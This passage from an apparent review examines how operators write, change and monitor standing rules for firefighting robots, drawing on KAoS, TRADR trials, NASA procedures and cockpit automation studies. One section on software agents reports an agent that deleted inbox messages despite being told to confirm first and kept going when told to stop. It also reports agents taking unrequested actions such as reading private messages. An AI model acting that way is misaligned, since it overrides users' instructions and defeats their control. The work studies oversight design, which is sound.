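The rule also gives the robot nothing to do between 14:41 and 14:43, when its battery is low but the team leader is free. If the crew hadn't called, the robot would have kept searching, and after 14:50 it could no longer have reached base. A second rule should make the robot ask her what to do when its battery is low and she is free. If she doesn't answer, it should return by itself while it still has enough charge.

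The rule also sets no deadline for returning to base. In Meneguzzi and colleagues' life cycle, a commitment can expire only while it is still conditional. Once detached, it becomes "violated" if the debtor cancels it, but a robot stuck indefinitely with a wheel caught on a hose would not be marked as having failed. Wording the rule as "returns to base within 20 minutes" would let the software recognise the failure.

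The robot might go out again after a battery change at 15:05, with 25 minutes left before the rule expires. People would naturally expect the rule to apply again. Meneguzzi and colleagues handle this by treating a rule as a template and tracking each use of it separately. Software that doesn't make this distinction might treat the rule as permanently finished after the 14:53 arrival.

### Permission and obligation

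The battery rule obliges the robot to return, but it doesn't establish that the robot may use the stairs to get there. KAoS, a system for writing and enforcing rules on software and robots, keeps these two matters apart. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008), in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, build every KAoS rule from four basic types:

| Type | Example at the plant |
|---|---|
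| Permitted | The ground robots may enter any open room on the second floor |
| Forbidden | A ground robot may not open a closed door without approval |
| Required | A ground robot must ask for approval when a closed door blocks its way |
| Not required | A ground robot need not report its arrival if the team leader is at base |

The second and third rows together make up the door rule. Separating them helps when something breaks. If the radio link fails, the robot can't ask, but it is still forbidden to open the door. With a single instruction to "ask, then open", the robot could open the door without anyone having received its question, if the software treated an undelivered question as a completed step.

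KAoS also requires the author to choose what happens when no rule applies. A "tyrannical" setting forbids everything that isn't explicitly permitted, while a "laissez-faire" setting permits everything that isn't explicitly forbidden. If the door rule didn't cover roller shutters, a robot could raise one under the laissez-faire setting. The tyrannical setting would prevent this, but the team leader would have to foresee and permit every harmless action. A sensible compromise is to use the tyrannical setting for anything that opens, cuts or moves part of the building, and a more permissive one for driving and looking.

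On robots, a component called a guard takes about ten milliseconds to check an action against the rules before the robot carries it out. *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2006) describes a demonstration in which an astronaut asked a robot for a photograph. The robot was too far away and a rule forbade it to move, so the task failed. The failure obliged the robot to tell the astronaut and, with the astronaut's approval, to try to pass the job to a second robot. The second robot beeped before it set off, because another rule required a warning before any movement. The robots themselves only needed to be able to move, beep and take a picture. The demonstration is good evidence that such rules can run on real robots, but it didn't measure whether operators could write them or foresee their effects.

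An authority can impose a KAoS rule on a robot, whereas a work agreement needs everyone's acceptance. The fire brigade would probably want to impose its ban on opening doors, including on robots borrowed from a neighbouring brigade. But an imposed rule can be in force even if the team leader has never read it.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for naval surveillance with uncrewed boats that divides actions by how much harm they could do. The boats carry out routine manoeuvres and inform the operator afterwards, but they wait for a person before taking safety-critical actions. Before the mission, designers can lock a task to human approval so that nobody can make it autonomous partway through. The design is still a concept, which the researchers developed through evaluations with four naval experts.

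Two descriptions of the design differ on when the boat may take safety-critical actions. One allows them only after human approval. The other, which is more detailed, also allows them when a visible countdown runs out. If the operator has left her screen, the boat would keep waiting under the first description but act under the second once the countdown ended. A rule that requires approval should therefore specify what happens if nobody answers.

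### When two sensible rules conflict

Suppose the brigade also has a rule that no robot may enter the stairwell while a crew is inside the building, since a 50-kilogram machine on the stairs could trap people who need to leave. This rule and the battery rule are both sensible, but they can conflict. If the crew is inside at 14:43 and the ground robot is on the second floor, the battery rule requires the robot to go home, but the stairwell rule forbids it from taking the only route there.

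Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003), in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, list three types of conflict that their system can detect. A robot can be both permitted and forbidden to do something, both required and not required to do it, or both required and forbidden to do it. The stairwell problem is of the third type, and it's hard to spot in advance because the two rules seem unrelated. Returning to base involves the stairs only when the robot is upstairs. The astronaut's photograph failed in a similar way, since nobody had forbidden the photograph itself.

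The simplest remedy is to rank the rules. If the battery rule ranks higher, the robot meets the crew on the stairs. If the stairwell rule ranks higher, as most fire officers would prefer, the robot waits on the landing. With 17% of its charge left and ten minutes to drive, it can wait seven minutes before it is stranded, or somewhat longer if it uses less power standing still.

The early version of KAoS ranked rules by a number and by how recently someone had updated them. By 2008 its developers had found that people struggled to choose meaningful numbers and to remember how one rule's number compared with the others. They added other ways to rank rules, including by the author's role and by grades such as high, medium and low. Ranking by recency is also risky, because correcting a spelling mistake in an old rule could lift it above a newer one.

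Specificity means that the narrower rule wins. In KAoS, a rule for one model of robot can override a rule for robots in general. This works well for exceptions, such as lifting a ban on entering an area when there is a fire. But it doesn't settle the stairwell conflict, because the battery rule is narrower about which robot and when, while the stairwell rule is narrower about where. The team leader would have to write the exception herself, for example by allowing a robot with a low battery onto the stairs once the crew has reached the third floor.

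KAoS can also trim the weaker rule until the two no longer overlap. Suppose a weak rule permits both ground robots to enter the corridor, the yard and the stairwell, which makes six combinations of robot and place. A stronger rule forbids robot 1 to enter the stairwell. Removing that combination leaves five, which the software expresses as two new rules:

- Robot 2 may enter the corridor, the yard and the stairwell.
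- Robot 1 may enter the corridor and the yard.

The logic is sound, but the team leader now has to keep track of two rules instead of one. Rules that also mention times, speeds or types of load can split further. Trimming can also leave a robot without instructions. If the software trimmed the battery rule to exclude routes through the stairwell, the contradiction would disappear, but the robot would still be on the second floor with 17% battery and no rule for what to do next.

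The third option is to ask the operator. KAoS can bring a conflict to a human administrator. It also rejects a new rule that contradicts an existing one of equal rank, and suggests repairs. The time when a rule is being written is a good time to ask, because its author is already thinking about it. Asking during the mission is much less promising here, since the battery rule becomes active only when the team leader is busy. She should settle the conflict beforehand by adding to the battery rule that if the stairwell is closed, the robot waits on the landing, clear of the steps, and alerts her.

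### Rules in ordinary language

Few fire officers will want to fill in antecedents and consequents. The KAoS editor offered a compromise, letting users build English sentences from menus of words that already had a meaning in the system. Speaking freely is quicker, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has a meaning for every word.

TRADR's software was meant to track who was doing which task by interpreting what team members said to each other. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues called the results of the 2017 evaluation disappointing. The researchers had little training data, and the users improvised in a language they didn't speak fluently instead of following the proposed protocol. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, handle improvised language far better, but they still have to convert it into something a robot can execute.

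In *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy* (2023), Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken had 12 people talk to three robots in virtual reality, each driven by GPT-4. They first tried to restrict the model to a fixed vocabulary of commands, but it did not always keep to it. They then switched to function calling, in which the model selects from a list of programmed actions and fills in the details. Most participants rarely explored what the robots could understand, apparently because they already had firm ideas about how to talk to a robot, while those who did had more natural conversations. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that problem with the vocabulary matters less than how the participants behaved. Operators who can say anything may still give only short commands and leave out the exceptions that a good rule needs.

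*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes a system with more checks between the request and the robot. A worker typed what to remove from an electric-car battery, and two robot arms removed it. Cameras first produced a written list of the parts and their positions. A language model then drafted several plans, and a second pass by a language model checked their format and order. A conventional program rejected any plan that mentioned a part the cameras hadn't seen. The researchers tested the system on 600 requests across 200 real scenes and concluded that it reliably turned requests into safe plans with little effort from the user.

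The final filter is valuable because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. It can stop the arms from reaching for a cable that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that the worker meant a different real cable. The worker could inspect and edit the plan before the arms moved, which reduced that risk. These requests were for immediate action, whereas a mistake in a standing rule may stay hidden until the rule's condition comes true, which took 43 minutes for the battery rule.

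Suppose the team leader says to the robot, "If you're getting low and I'm tied up, come home and let me know." A language model could turn this into a valid rule with the wrong content at several points:

| Her words | What she means | A plausible mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| "getting low" | Battery below 20% | Battery below 10%, the maker's warning level |
| "and" | Both conditions must hold | Either condition is enough |
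| "tied up" | On the radio or marked as busy | Hasn't touched the screen for a minute |
| "home" | The base beside the command post | The point where the robot was last switched on |
| "let me know" | Report on arrival | Report on departure |

A robot could measure or do everything in the last column, so a check for invented objects or actions would pass every entry. Reading the rule back to her in smooth English may not help either, because "I'll come home if I'm low and you're tied up" repeats the ambiguities.

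A better check is to show her a few cases. Two conditions give four combinations, and under her rule the robot returns in only one of them. If the software has turned "and" into "or", the robot returns in three, including when its battery is at 90% and she is on the radio. In a list of the four outcomes, she would immediately notice this error, which she could easily miss in a sentence.

### Faults to look for before accepting a rule

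- **Vague trigger.** "Low", "busy" and "near the leak" each need a measurement and a limit. It also helps to specify how long the reading must last, since a battery gauge can dip below 20% while the motors strain on a ramp and recover at the top.
- **Missing expiry.** The rule needs a time or event that ends it, and the task needs its own deadline. Otherwise the relief team may inherit a rule that nobody on it has seen, and a stuck robot may count as still on its way.
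- **Unmeasurable condition.** A precise condition is useless if the system can't detect it. TRADR's software was supposed to recognise when tasks started and stopped, but in the 2017 evaluation those triggers never fired and people had to update the task list by hand. During one outing they entered only 23% of the tasks and changes. A rule that began "when the second floor has been searched" would often have waited for an entry that nobody made.
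- **No named person to tell.** "Reports on arrival" needs a recipient. A role often works better than a personal name, because people change places. In an exercise on a Navy pier with two people and five robots, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains*, used rules that looked up who currently held a role before sending the message. A role can be empty for ten minutes during a handover, so the rule should also name a second person.

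## Letting operators accept and change rules during work

Operators sometimes find out that a rule is wrong only after the robot has followed it for a while. By 14:20, the ground robot on the second floor has stopped at ten office doors. Each time, the team leader has looked at the camera picture, checked the gas reading and told the robot to go in. She now wants it to enter offices without asking but keep asking about the laboratory, and she has perhaps two minutes between radio calls to change the rule.

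### Approving an action, vetoing it or approving a rule

An interface could give the operator one of three kinds of control. If she must approve each action, the robot waits at the door until she answers. If she has a veto, the robot announces that it is about to open the door and goes ahead unless she stops it in time. If she is asked to approve a standing rule, her answer applies to every office door from then on.

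Aviation researchers call action-by-action approval "management by consent". Under "management by exception", the automation may start an action by itself, and the pilot steps in only to stop or change it.

Suppose there are 12 offices left and the team leader needs 20 seconds to judge a door.

| | Approve each door | Veto a door | Approve a rule for offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her attention | Four minutes in all | Four minutes if she checks every notice | Perhaps two minutes, once |
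| If she is on the radio | The robot waits | The door opens | The door opens |
| What she controls | Every door | Every door she looks at in time | The type of door and the conditions |
| Likely mistake | Approving out of habit | Missing a notice | Covering a door she hadn't thought of |

The operator has to examine every door to know which ones to veto, so vetoing takes less attention than approving only if she leaves some doors unexamined. If radio calls keep her from looking half the time, about six doors will open without her judgement. That may be tolerable for offices, but not for rooms that may hold vapour.

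In a survey from around 2000, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. Low importance is a better reason than being busy for asking pilots to approve fewer actions, because a busy pilot is also less likely to catch an action that needs a veto.

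### What pilots consent to without noticing

Consent gives an operator control only if she understands what she is consenting to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each scenario contained a conflict, either because the instruction included incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately.

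The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives a likely reason. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the displays that would confirm what they expect, so they overlook other changes. In some flight computers, for example, choosing a different landing runway also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. The pilot sees the new runway and doesn't think to check the limits.

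The team leader could make the same mistake with a door. She approves "open door", and the robot opens it and wedges it open so it can get back out. She checks the picture, sees an open door and a safe room, and moves on, but the door can no longer keep vapour out of the corridor.

Automating part of the consent process can make this worse. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded controllers' instructions into the aircraft automatically. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice when an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to correct it or tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly. They had lost track of their altitude, which they needed to judge the instruction.

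### The TRADR rule dialog

TRADR, the project that tested the six-part work agreement, let firefighters use standing rules on real robots. In the project's fourth year, its developers added a settings dialog to the team's display software that let people accept or change an agreement during a mission. The agreements covered task allocation and communication, including when robots sent notifications.

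The researchers tried the agreements with firefighters twice in 2017 and revised some of them based on what they saw and heard. In June, at a fire brigade school in Rotterdam, they also tested software that warned people when a task was likely to fail. It could predict, for instance, that smoke at the destination would disable a laser scanner the robot needed there, or that the battery wouldn't last. The firefighters found these warnings useful.

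The larger test took place in November at a training plant, also in Rotterdam. *Persistent Robot-Assisted Disaster Response* (de Greeff, Mioch and colleagues, 2018) describes an imagined explosion that had partly collapsed the buildings, with possible victims inside and a risk of further blasts. Teams of firefighters carried out ten robot sorties. They had four ground robots with different equipment but could send out only two at a time, so the team leader had to choose which to use. They found all the victims and identified all the hazards. The system also ran more reliably than in earlier years.

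Mioch and colleagues reported that the officers could specify rules and that the robot followed them. This is the most direct evidence that people can change such rules in the field, but ten sorties are too few to establish how dependable the arrangement is. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues don't report how often robots followed operators' rules. A human observer rated workload, so the exercise didn't test whether software could detect when a team leader was busy.

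The firefighters' comments support using written agreements rather than informal habits. In discussions before and after the mission, they agreed that a team needs an explicit understanding of how its members, including robots, communicate and divide tasks. They said the details depend on the mission, the current task and the people involved. Team leaders differed on how to set the agreements, which the researchers took as support for making them adjustable. This disagreement also means that a relief team leader may inherit settings she would not have chosen.

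The firefighters' training was also limited. They had one full day, more than in previous years, and tried every function, but they didn't master the system. During the exercise they left some functions unused or only partly used. de Greeff and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the automation was supposed to make the firefighters' work easier. The paper doesn't list these functions, so it's unclear whether the rule dialog was among them.

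The concept of "inert knowledge" in Olson's review may help explain it. This is knowledge that pilots have learned but can't recall when they need it, often because they rarely use it. Changing a robot's rule mid-mission would also be a rare task for most fire officers.

It would also take them away from other work. The firefighters valued an accurate task list in the system but said that turning aside to update it was too demanding. A rule dialog requires a similar switch of attention, though less often. They also complained that the display didn't distinguish working robots from ones that had lost their connection, so the developers labelled each robot online or offline. Anyone changing a rule needs that label, because the change can't reach a robot that is out of contact.

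A design pattern for working agreements between people and automated systems appeared in 2017. A design pattern is a reusable outline of a solution to a recurring problem. This one explains why such agreements are needed, where they are suitable, what they require and how to measure whether they work. According to the pattern, one arrangement is unlikely to suit every system. The pattern's references include letters of agreement between air traffic control centres, such as one from 1990 between Los Angeles and Tijuana.

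The pattern is still a design proposal, whereas TRADR had working software and users. But TRADR produced little evidence of whether the agreements improved the mission, and the pattern's approach to measurement would have helped with that. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues discuss an earlier set of patterns that treats people and machines as more or less equal partners. Those patterns don't fit a fire brigade well, because the team leader can give orders to everyone else on the team.

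### NASA's settings for each step

The team leader could avoid writing a new rule during the mission if someone had prepared the alternatives beforehand. In 2008, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, described software that did this for spaceflight procedures, which are written lists of steps for operating a spacecraft. The user could choose one of three settings for a whole procedure, a step or a single instruction:

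- **Manual:** a person carries out the action, and the software keeps track of their place in the procedure.
- **Consent:** the software carries out the action after a person approves it.
- **Automated:** the software carries out the action as soon as its conditions are met.

An instruction without its own setting inherits the setting of its step, and a step without its own setting inherits that of the procedure. The user can therefore automate a long procedure with one choice, then require consent for the steps that worry her.

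The operator can't automate every step, however. Some steps lack the sensors or commands that software would need. Flight rules, NASA's standing limits on operations, may also reserve an action for a person or require approval every time. Procedure writers record these limits in advance. Similarly, the fire brigade could lock the rule for the solvent store and let the team leader adjust the rule for offices.

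If a step can be done manually or automatically, procedure writers prepare both versions together. Changing the setting then selects a version that NASA has already checked, so the procedure doesn't need a costly new certification. This is the design's main advantage over a dialog that lets people rewrite a rule freely, but it only helps with changes that someone foresaw.

The researchers tested the software on a detailed simulation of the International Space Station's power system. After a switch tripped, they successfully ran a 16-step repair procedure twice, first with every step manual and then with eight steps automated. The second run seemed faster because nobody had to find the right display before reading a value, but the researchers call this evidence anecdotal. They also encoded 16 procedures for Centaur, a humanoid robot on a mobile base, and had evaluated five of them by the time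 of publication.

Writing the automatic versions showed that the original procedures often omitted the conditions for starting a step or considering it finished, because flight controllers learned them in training. A brigade would probably find similar omissions if it tried to write down when an experienced officer opens a door.

The tests showed that the software could execute the settings, but they didn't measure how well people chose them. The researchers changed the settings just before each procedure began, which is easier than changing them halfway through. If someone refused consent, the software stopped the entire procedure. If the ground robot worked like that, refusing to let it open one door would end the search.

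### Approval rules in software agents

Many people now face similar choices with software agents, which use language models to carry out tasks on a computer. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems for interface features that regulators might require. One such feature lets users write rules about when an agent must ask for approval, and these rules override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions.

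Feng and colleagues also warn that a user's rule may be ambiguous, an agent may nudge her towards saying yes, and a malicious rule may switch off a safeguard. Giving an agent an instruction also doesn't necessarily enforce it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

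Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose learning from the user's answers. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, it may be safe to automate those decisions, while frequent refusals may call for tighter limits. At the plant, the software would stop asking about office doors after the ten approvals.

A team leader who repeatedly approves requests may have stopped checking them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference.

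An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the worry is that one office door in five is unsafe to open, and that the team leader always spots an unsafe one if she looks. If she looked every time, the chance of ten approvals in a row would be

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Ten approvals would then be good evidence that the offices are safer than feared, since they would be about nine times as likely if every door were safe. If she was clicking without looking, she would approve all ten whatever the doors were like. With an even chance that she was looking throughout or not at all, the probability of ten approvals is

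(11% + 100%) / 2 ≈ 55%

If every door is safe, the same ten approvals are now less than twice as likely as they would be if one in five doors were unsafe. More approvals would add little evidence, because an inattentive operator can keep approving whether or not the doors are safe.

Many agents also offer an "always allow" button, which lets users change the rule themselves. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the button reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do without asking. Tired users may press it for the wrong reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Many prompts show only the agent's proposed command, not its effect on the user's files.

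Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that writing rules in advance is a better way to use people's attention. In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
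|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model approved some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The participant wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

Participants who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment compared whole designs, so it can't isolate the cause. Their total time, including writing the rules, wasn't reliably shorter than the other group's.

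This is a useful warning about standing rules, but the figures call for some caution. The actions had no real consequences, and participants may have found some of them helpful. For example, most participants in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group differed significantly only from the group that approved every action.

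Asking people for approval more often doesn't guarantee better control. Even participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the actions they hadn't requested, which also supports the older finding about pilots.

TRADR used past decisions more cautiously. A team leader could link a new type of task to a type of discovery, for instance by adding an inspection before anyone tried to put out a fire. When the robots found another fire, the software proposed an inspection, and the team leader still decided whether to assign it. The developers wanted changes to come from her because software that learns by itself can become harder to predict. They still had to test this approach with firefighters. For the office doors, a similar system would suggest a new rule after ten approvals and let the team leader decide whether to accept it.

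### A procedure for changing a rule

Evidence from cockpits, TRADR, NASA and software agents suggests six steps for making such a change, but none of these studies tested the whole sequence.

1. **Propose.** The team leader or the software suggests a change, such as letting ground robot 1 open office doors on the second floor without asking while the corridor's gas reading stays below the brigade's limit. As with NASA's flight rules, the interface offers only changes that the brigade permits. If the software makes the suggestion, it should give its reason, in this case the ten approvals.

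2. **Preview.** The interface marks on the floor plan every door that the robot could now open unasked. The team leader expects 12 but sees 13, because an old plan labels a chemical store as an office. The extra door needs to stand out, though. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page still missed an error on it because of the cluttered layout.

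3. **Accept.** She excludes the store and accepts the rule. The robot's software then confirms that it has received the change and can measure the gas. Until that confirmation arrives, the robot keeps asking, and the display shows that the old rule still applies. The leader of the waiting crew also needs to know, since his people may be relying on closed doors.

4. **Limit in time.** The permission ends at 15:00 or when the robot leaves the floor, whichever comes first, and the robot then goes back to asking. Olson points out that errors become harder to detect as the delay between an instruction and its effect grows, and that a relief crew may end up monitoring behaviour that somebody else set up. A short limit reduces both problems. If the team leader has to renew the rule every five minutes, though, she will soon be renewing it out of habit.

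5. **Review.** At a quiet moment, the team leader looks at what the robot did that it would previously have asked about. By 14:40 it might have opened seven doors, one of them with a gas reading just under the limit. That is a reason to tighten the condition even though nothing went wrong. Review is poor protection against a single disastrous opening, so doors that could release vapour should stay under action-by-action approval.

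6. **Withdraw.** The team leader can end the permission at any time with one control and without anyone else's agreement. She shouldn't have to edit the rule to do so. In a study of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, as opposed to taking manual control. Withdrawal should bring back the earlier door rule, since deleting the new one and leaving nothing in its place could let the robot open any door. The designers also have to decide beforehand whether a robot that is halfway through a door should stop, finish or back out. Finally, she needs a separate way to refuse one door while keeping the permission for the others, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues recommend for software agents.

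## How notifications can hide what a rule does

After changing a rule, the team leader has to judge from the messages on her screen whether the change was good. She can misjudge the rule even if every message is true, because the robots report only some of what they do.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether operators notice a rule's effect. The TRADR trials came closest, but the success Mioch and colleagues reported was in the robot's behaviour, which a firefighter could have watched without realising that a rule caused it. The claim that notifications hide rule effects is therefore an inference from how these systems work and from experiments on robot displays, cockpits and software that recommends plans.

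### What silence can mean

Under the gas rule, a ground robot backs out to the last safe place when the reading passes the brigade's limit. Suppose ground robot 2 has spent ten minutes in a corridor and the team leader has had no message about gas. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What is happening in the corridor | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| The condition never arose | The air is below the limit | Carry on |
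| The robot followed the rule without reporting it | The robot has met vapour and backed away | Keep the crew out |
| The software is holding the message back | The robot has met vapour and backed away | Read the message before sending anyone in |
| Detection failed | Nobody knows | Check the sensor |

Her screen looks the same in all four cases.

There are good reasons for both quiet handling and held messages. The team leader delegated the search so that she wouldn't have to hear about every metre of it. TRADR's robots timed their notifications to how busy a person was, which avoids interrupting someone during a radio call. *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (Leijnse, 2021) used work agreements to set whom the system notifies and what kind of notification it sends. One rule can then suppress notifications about another. A team leader who accepted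 a "no interruptions on the radio" rule in the morning may not connect it with the missing gas messages in the afternoon.

Detection failures are harder to defend but easy to create by accident. TRADR's display could freeze when the project's database was slow to respond. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues describe a repair that gave each database request its own thread, a separate strand of the program, so that the display kept running even if one request got stuck or died. The repair was sensible, but it can hide a failure that a frozen screen would have revealed. After a request dies, the display can go on showing old information in a window that looks normal, unless it also shows how old the information is.

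### A sortie in which the gas rule triggers 20 times

A hypothetical mission shows how much notifications can differ from what happened. Ground robot 2 searches the ground floor from 14:00 to 14:40, and the gas reading exceeds the limit 20 times. Each time, the robot backs out, waits for the reading to settle and tries again, which takes about a minute.

The designers have suppressed messages about robot retreats shorter than three metres, since few people want to hear about such small movements. The software also holds messages while the team leader is on the radio.

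| Times the rule triggered | Where | What the team leader receives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Loading bay | A message each time, at once |
| 5 | Workshop, during her radio call | Five messages together at 14:26, when the call ends |
| 12 | Corridor beside the solvent store | Nothing, because every retreat is short |

By 14:40 she has received eight messages. She would reasonably conclude from them that the loading bay and the workshop have a vapour problem and the corridor doesn't. If the crew asked her for a safe way through the building, she might well send them down the corridor, where the robot met vapour more often than everywhere else combined.

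She could also misjudge when and where the robot encountered the vapour. Five messages arriving in the same second look like a sudden release. If they show only when they arrived, and the map places them at the robot's current location, she may think the canteen has just filled with vapour, when the robot had encountered it in the workshop several minutes earlier.

The robot also appears slow. The gas rule took up 20 of the 40 minutes, but the messages account for only eight. The team leader sees that the robot has covered half the ground she expected, and she has no explanation for 12 of the missing minutes. She may decide that it is bad at corridors and take the joystick, and she could then drive it into the vapour it had been avoiding.

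The three-metre filter causes most of this trouble. It sorts retreats by how far the robot moved. That distance is a fair measure of how much the retreat disrupted the search, but it has little to do with whether a person could safely stand there.

A short calculation gives an idea of how little the silence is worth. Suppose the team leader thinks there is a 50% chance of vapour in the next room, and that vapour would trigger the rule three times in ten minutes. In this sortie, three triggers out of 20, or 15%, produced an immediate message. If each trigger in the next room has the same 15% chance, the chance that all three pass without one is

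0.85³ ≈ 61%

Silence is certain if there is no vapour. After ten silent minutes, the chance of vapour is therefore

0.61 / (0.61 + 1) ≈ 38%

So ten minutes without a message should lower her estimate of the chance of vapour only from 50% to 38%. If every trigger produced an immediate message, the same silence would practically rule vapour out, provided the sensor worked. Even 38% is too low if the next room is as cramped as the corridor. Every retreat there would be short, so no trigger would produce a message, and her estimate should stay at 50%.

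### Messages that leave out the rule

A message can also arrive promptly and describe the event correctly without naming the rule behind it. If the message is "Ground robot 1 is returning to base", the cause might be a low battery, a high gas reading or a lost radio link. The team leader would fetch a charged battery in the first case, warn the crew in the second and move a radio relay in the third.

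If she guesses wrong, she may also edit the wrong rule. Suppose she blames the battery rule and lowers its threshold from 20% to 15% to keep the robot in the building longer. The gas rule still sends the robot back, and the robot now has less charge to spare on days when the battery rule triggers its return.

Bans are harder still to report because they prevent actions. Under the stairwell rule, a robot might search another room on the ground floor instead of taking the stairs. The message "searching room 12" would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the rule had kept the robot off the second floor. Software that checks each action before the robot carries it out, as the guard in KAoS does, could record the actions it blocks. But if the robot's route planner already excludes the stairs, there will be no blocked action to record.

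In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) tested a display that showed when a robot was in trouble but not why. They added a health bar, like those in video games, to the screen of a simulated robot, which people could drive by joystick or send to waypoints. Software scored how well the robot could do its job, from 0 to 1, and the bar shaded from green through amber to red as the score fell. Rough ground and noise in the laser scanner could both lower the score, so the colour didn't show which had caused the drop.

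Eight people used the robot with and without the bar while judging whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes matched. With the bar, they drove manually for 64.6% of the time that the robot was unhealthy, compared with 45.2% without it. Their accuracy on the shapes fell from 94.6% to 90.1%, and journey times were almost the same. The lower accuracy suggests that the bar gave people one more thing to look at, although Ramesh and colleagues had expected it to reduce the effort of watching the robot.

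The bar clearly influenced people, but it's less clear that it helped. The robot was unhealthy for 62% of the run with the bar and 78% without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only eight people. Ramesh and colleagues also tested each version of the display in a different arena, so the arenas may explain some of the results.

Before anyone explained the bar, one participant mistook its number for a timer. Three thought the colours sometimes didn't match the robot's state. One of them said red and green showed which level of autonomy to use, but amber was confusing because it didn't suggest an action. Participants new to robots relied more on the colours, while experienced operators wanted more of the information behind them.

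Naming the cause might have helped drivers respond to amber. A driver who knows the laser is noisy can take the joystick and steer by camera. If she knows the ground is rough, she may prefer to leave the robot on its planned route and slow it down.

### Mode changes that people miss

In January 1992, an Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same two digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. The cockpit displayed the mode, but the crew apparently didn't notice it was the wrong one.

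Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747 pilots during an hour-long simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at the indicators showing what the automation was doing. They often didn't check a mode they had just selected, or notice when the aircraft changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the indicator without working out what it meant for the flight. More recently, SafeTeam, an aviation project on digital assistants, listed complacency and operators falling out of the loop among the problems that badly designed automation can make worse.

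Mavridou and colleagues' 2026 taxonomy includes ten useful requirements for mode-change notices, but the cockpit evidence suggests that a robot could meet them with an indicator that nobody looks at. The requirements also don't cover rules that change while the mode stays the same.

The team leader couldn't keep up if she got a notice every time a rule changed state. With 36 rules across three robots, and each rule changing state once every ten minutes, she would get a notice about every 17 seconds.

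Some of these changes matter much more to the supervisor than others. When the permission to open office doors ends at 15:00, the robot goes back to asking, so she will be reminded the next time it asks. When a ban ends at 15:00, nothing alerts her, and she may find out only at 15:04, when the robot does what was banned. Notices should therefore prioritize changes that let a robot do more without her, and changes in whom it tells. A change that makes a rule stricter can usually just be logged, unless it also stops work that somebody is waiting for. How insistent the remaining notices should be depends on alarm thresholds, which also have to account for false alarms.

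### Alerts that draw attention away from the robots

An alert that works well can make people stop watching the robots. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), 22 people, mostly students, supervised simulated robots that drove back and forth over a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to veer off its path. If the participant didn't steer it back within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped.

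The screen showed a list of the robots beside the map. In half the runs, an orange icon in the list marked any robot that had gone off course, while in the rest people had to spot the deviation on the map. Each person did four runs of two and a half minutes, one for each combination of three or six robots with or without the icon. One participant never intervened, so the analysis covers the other 21.

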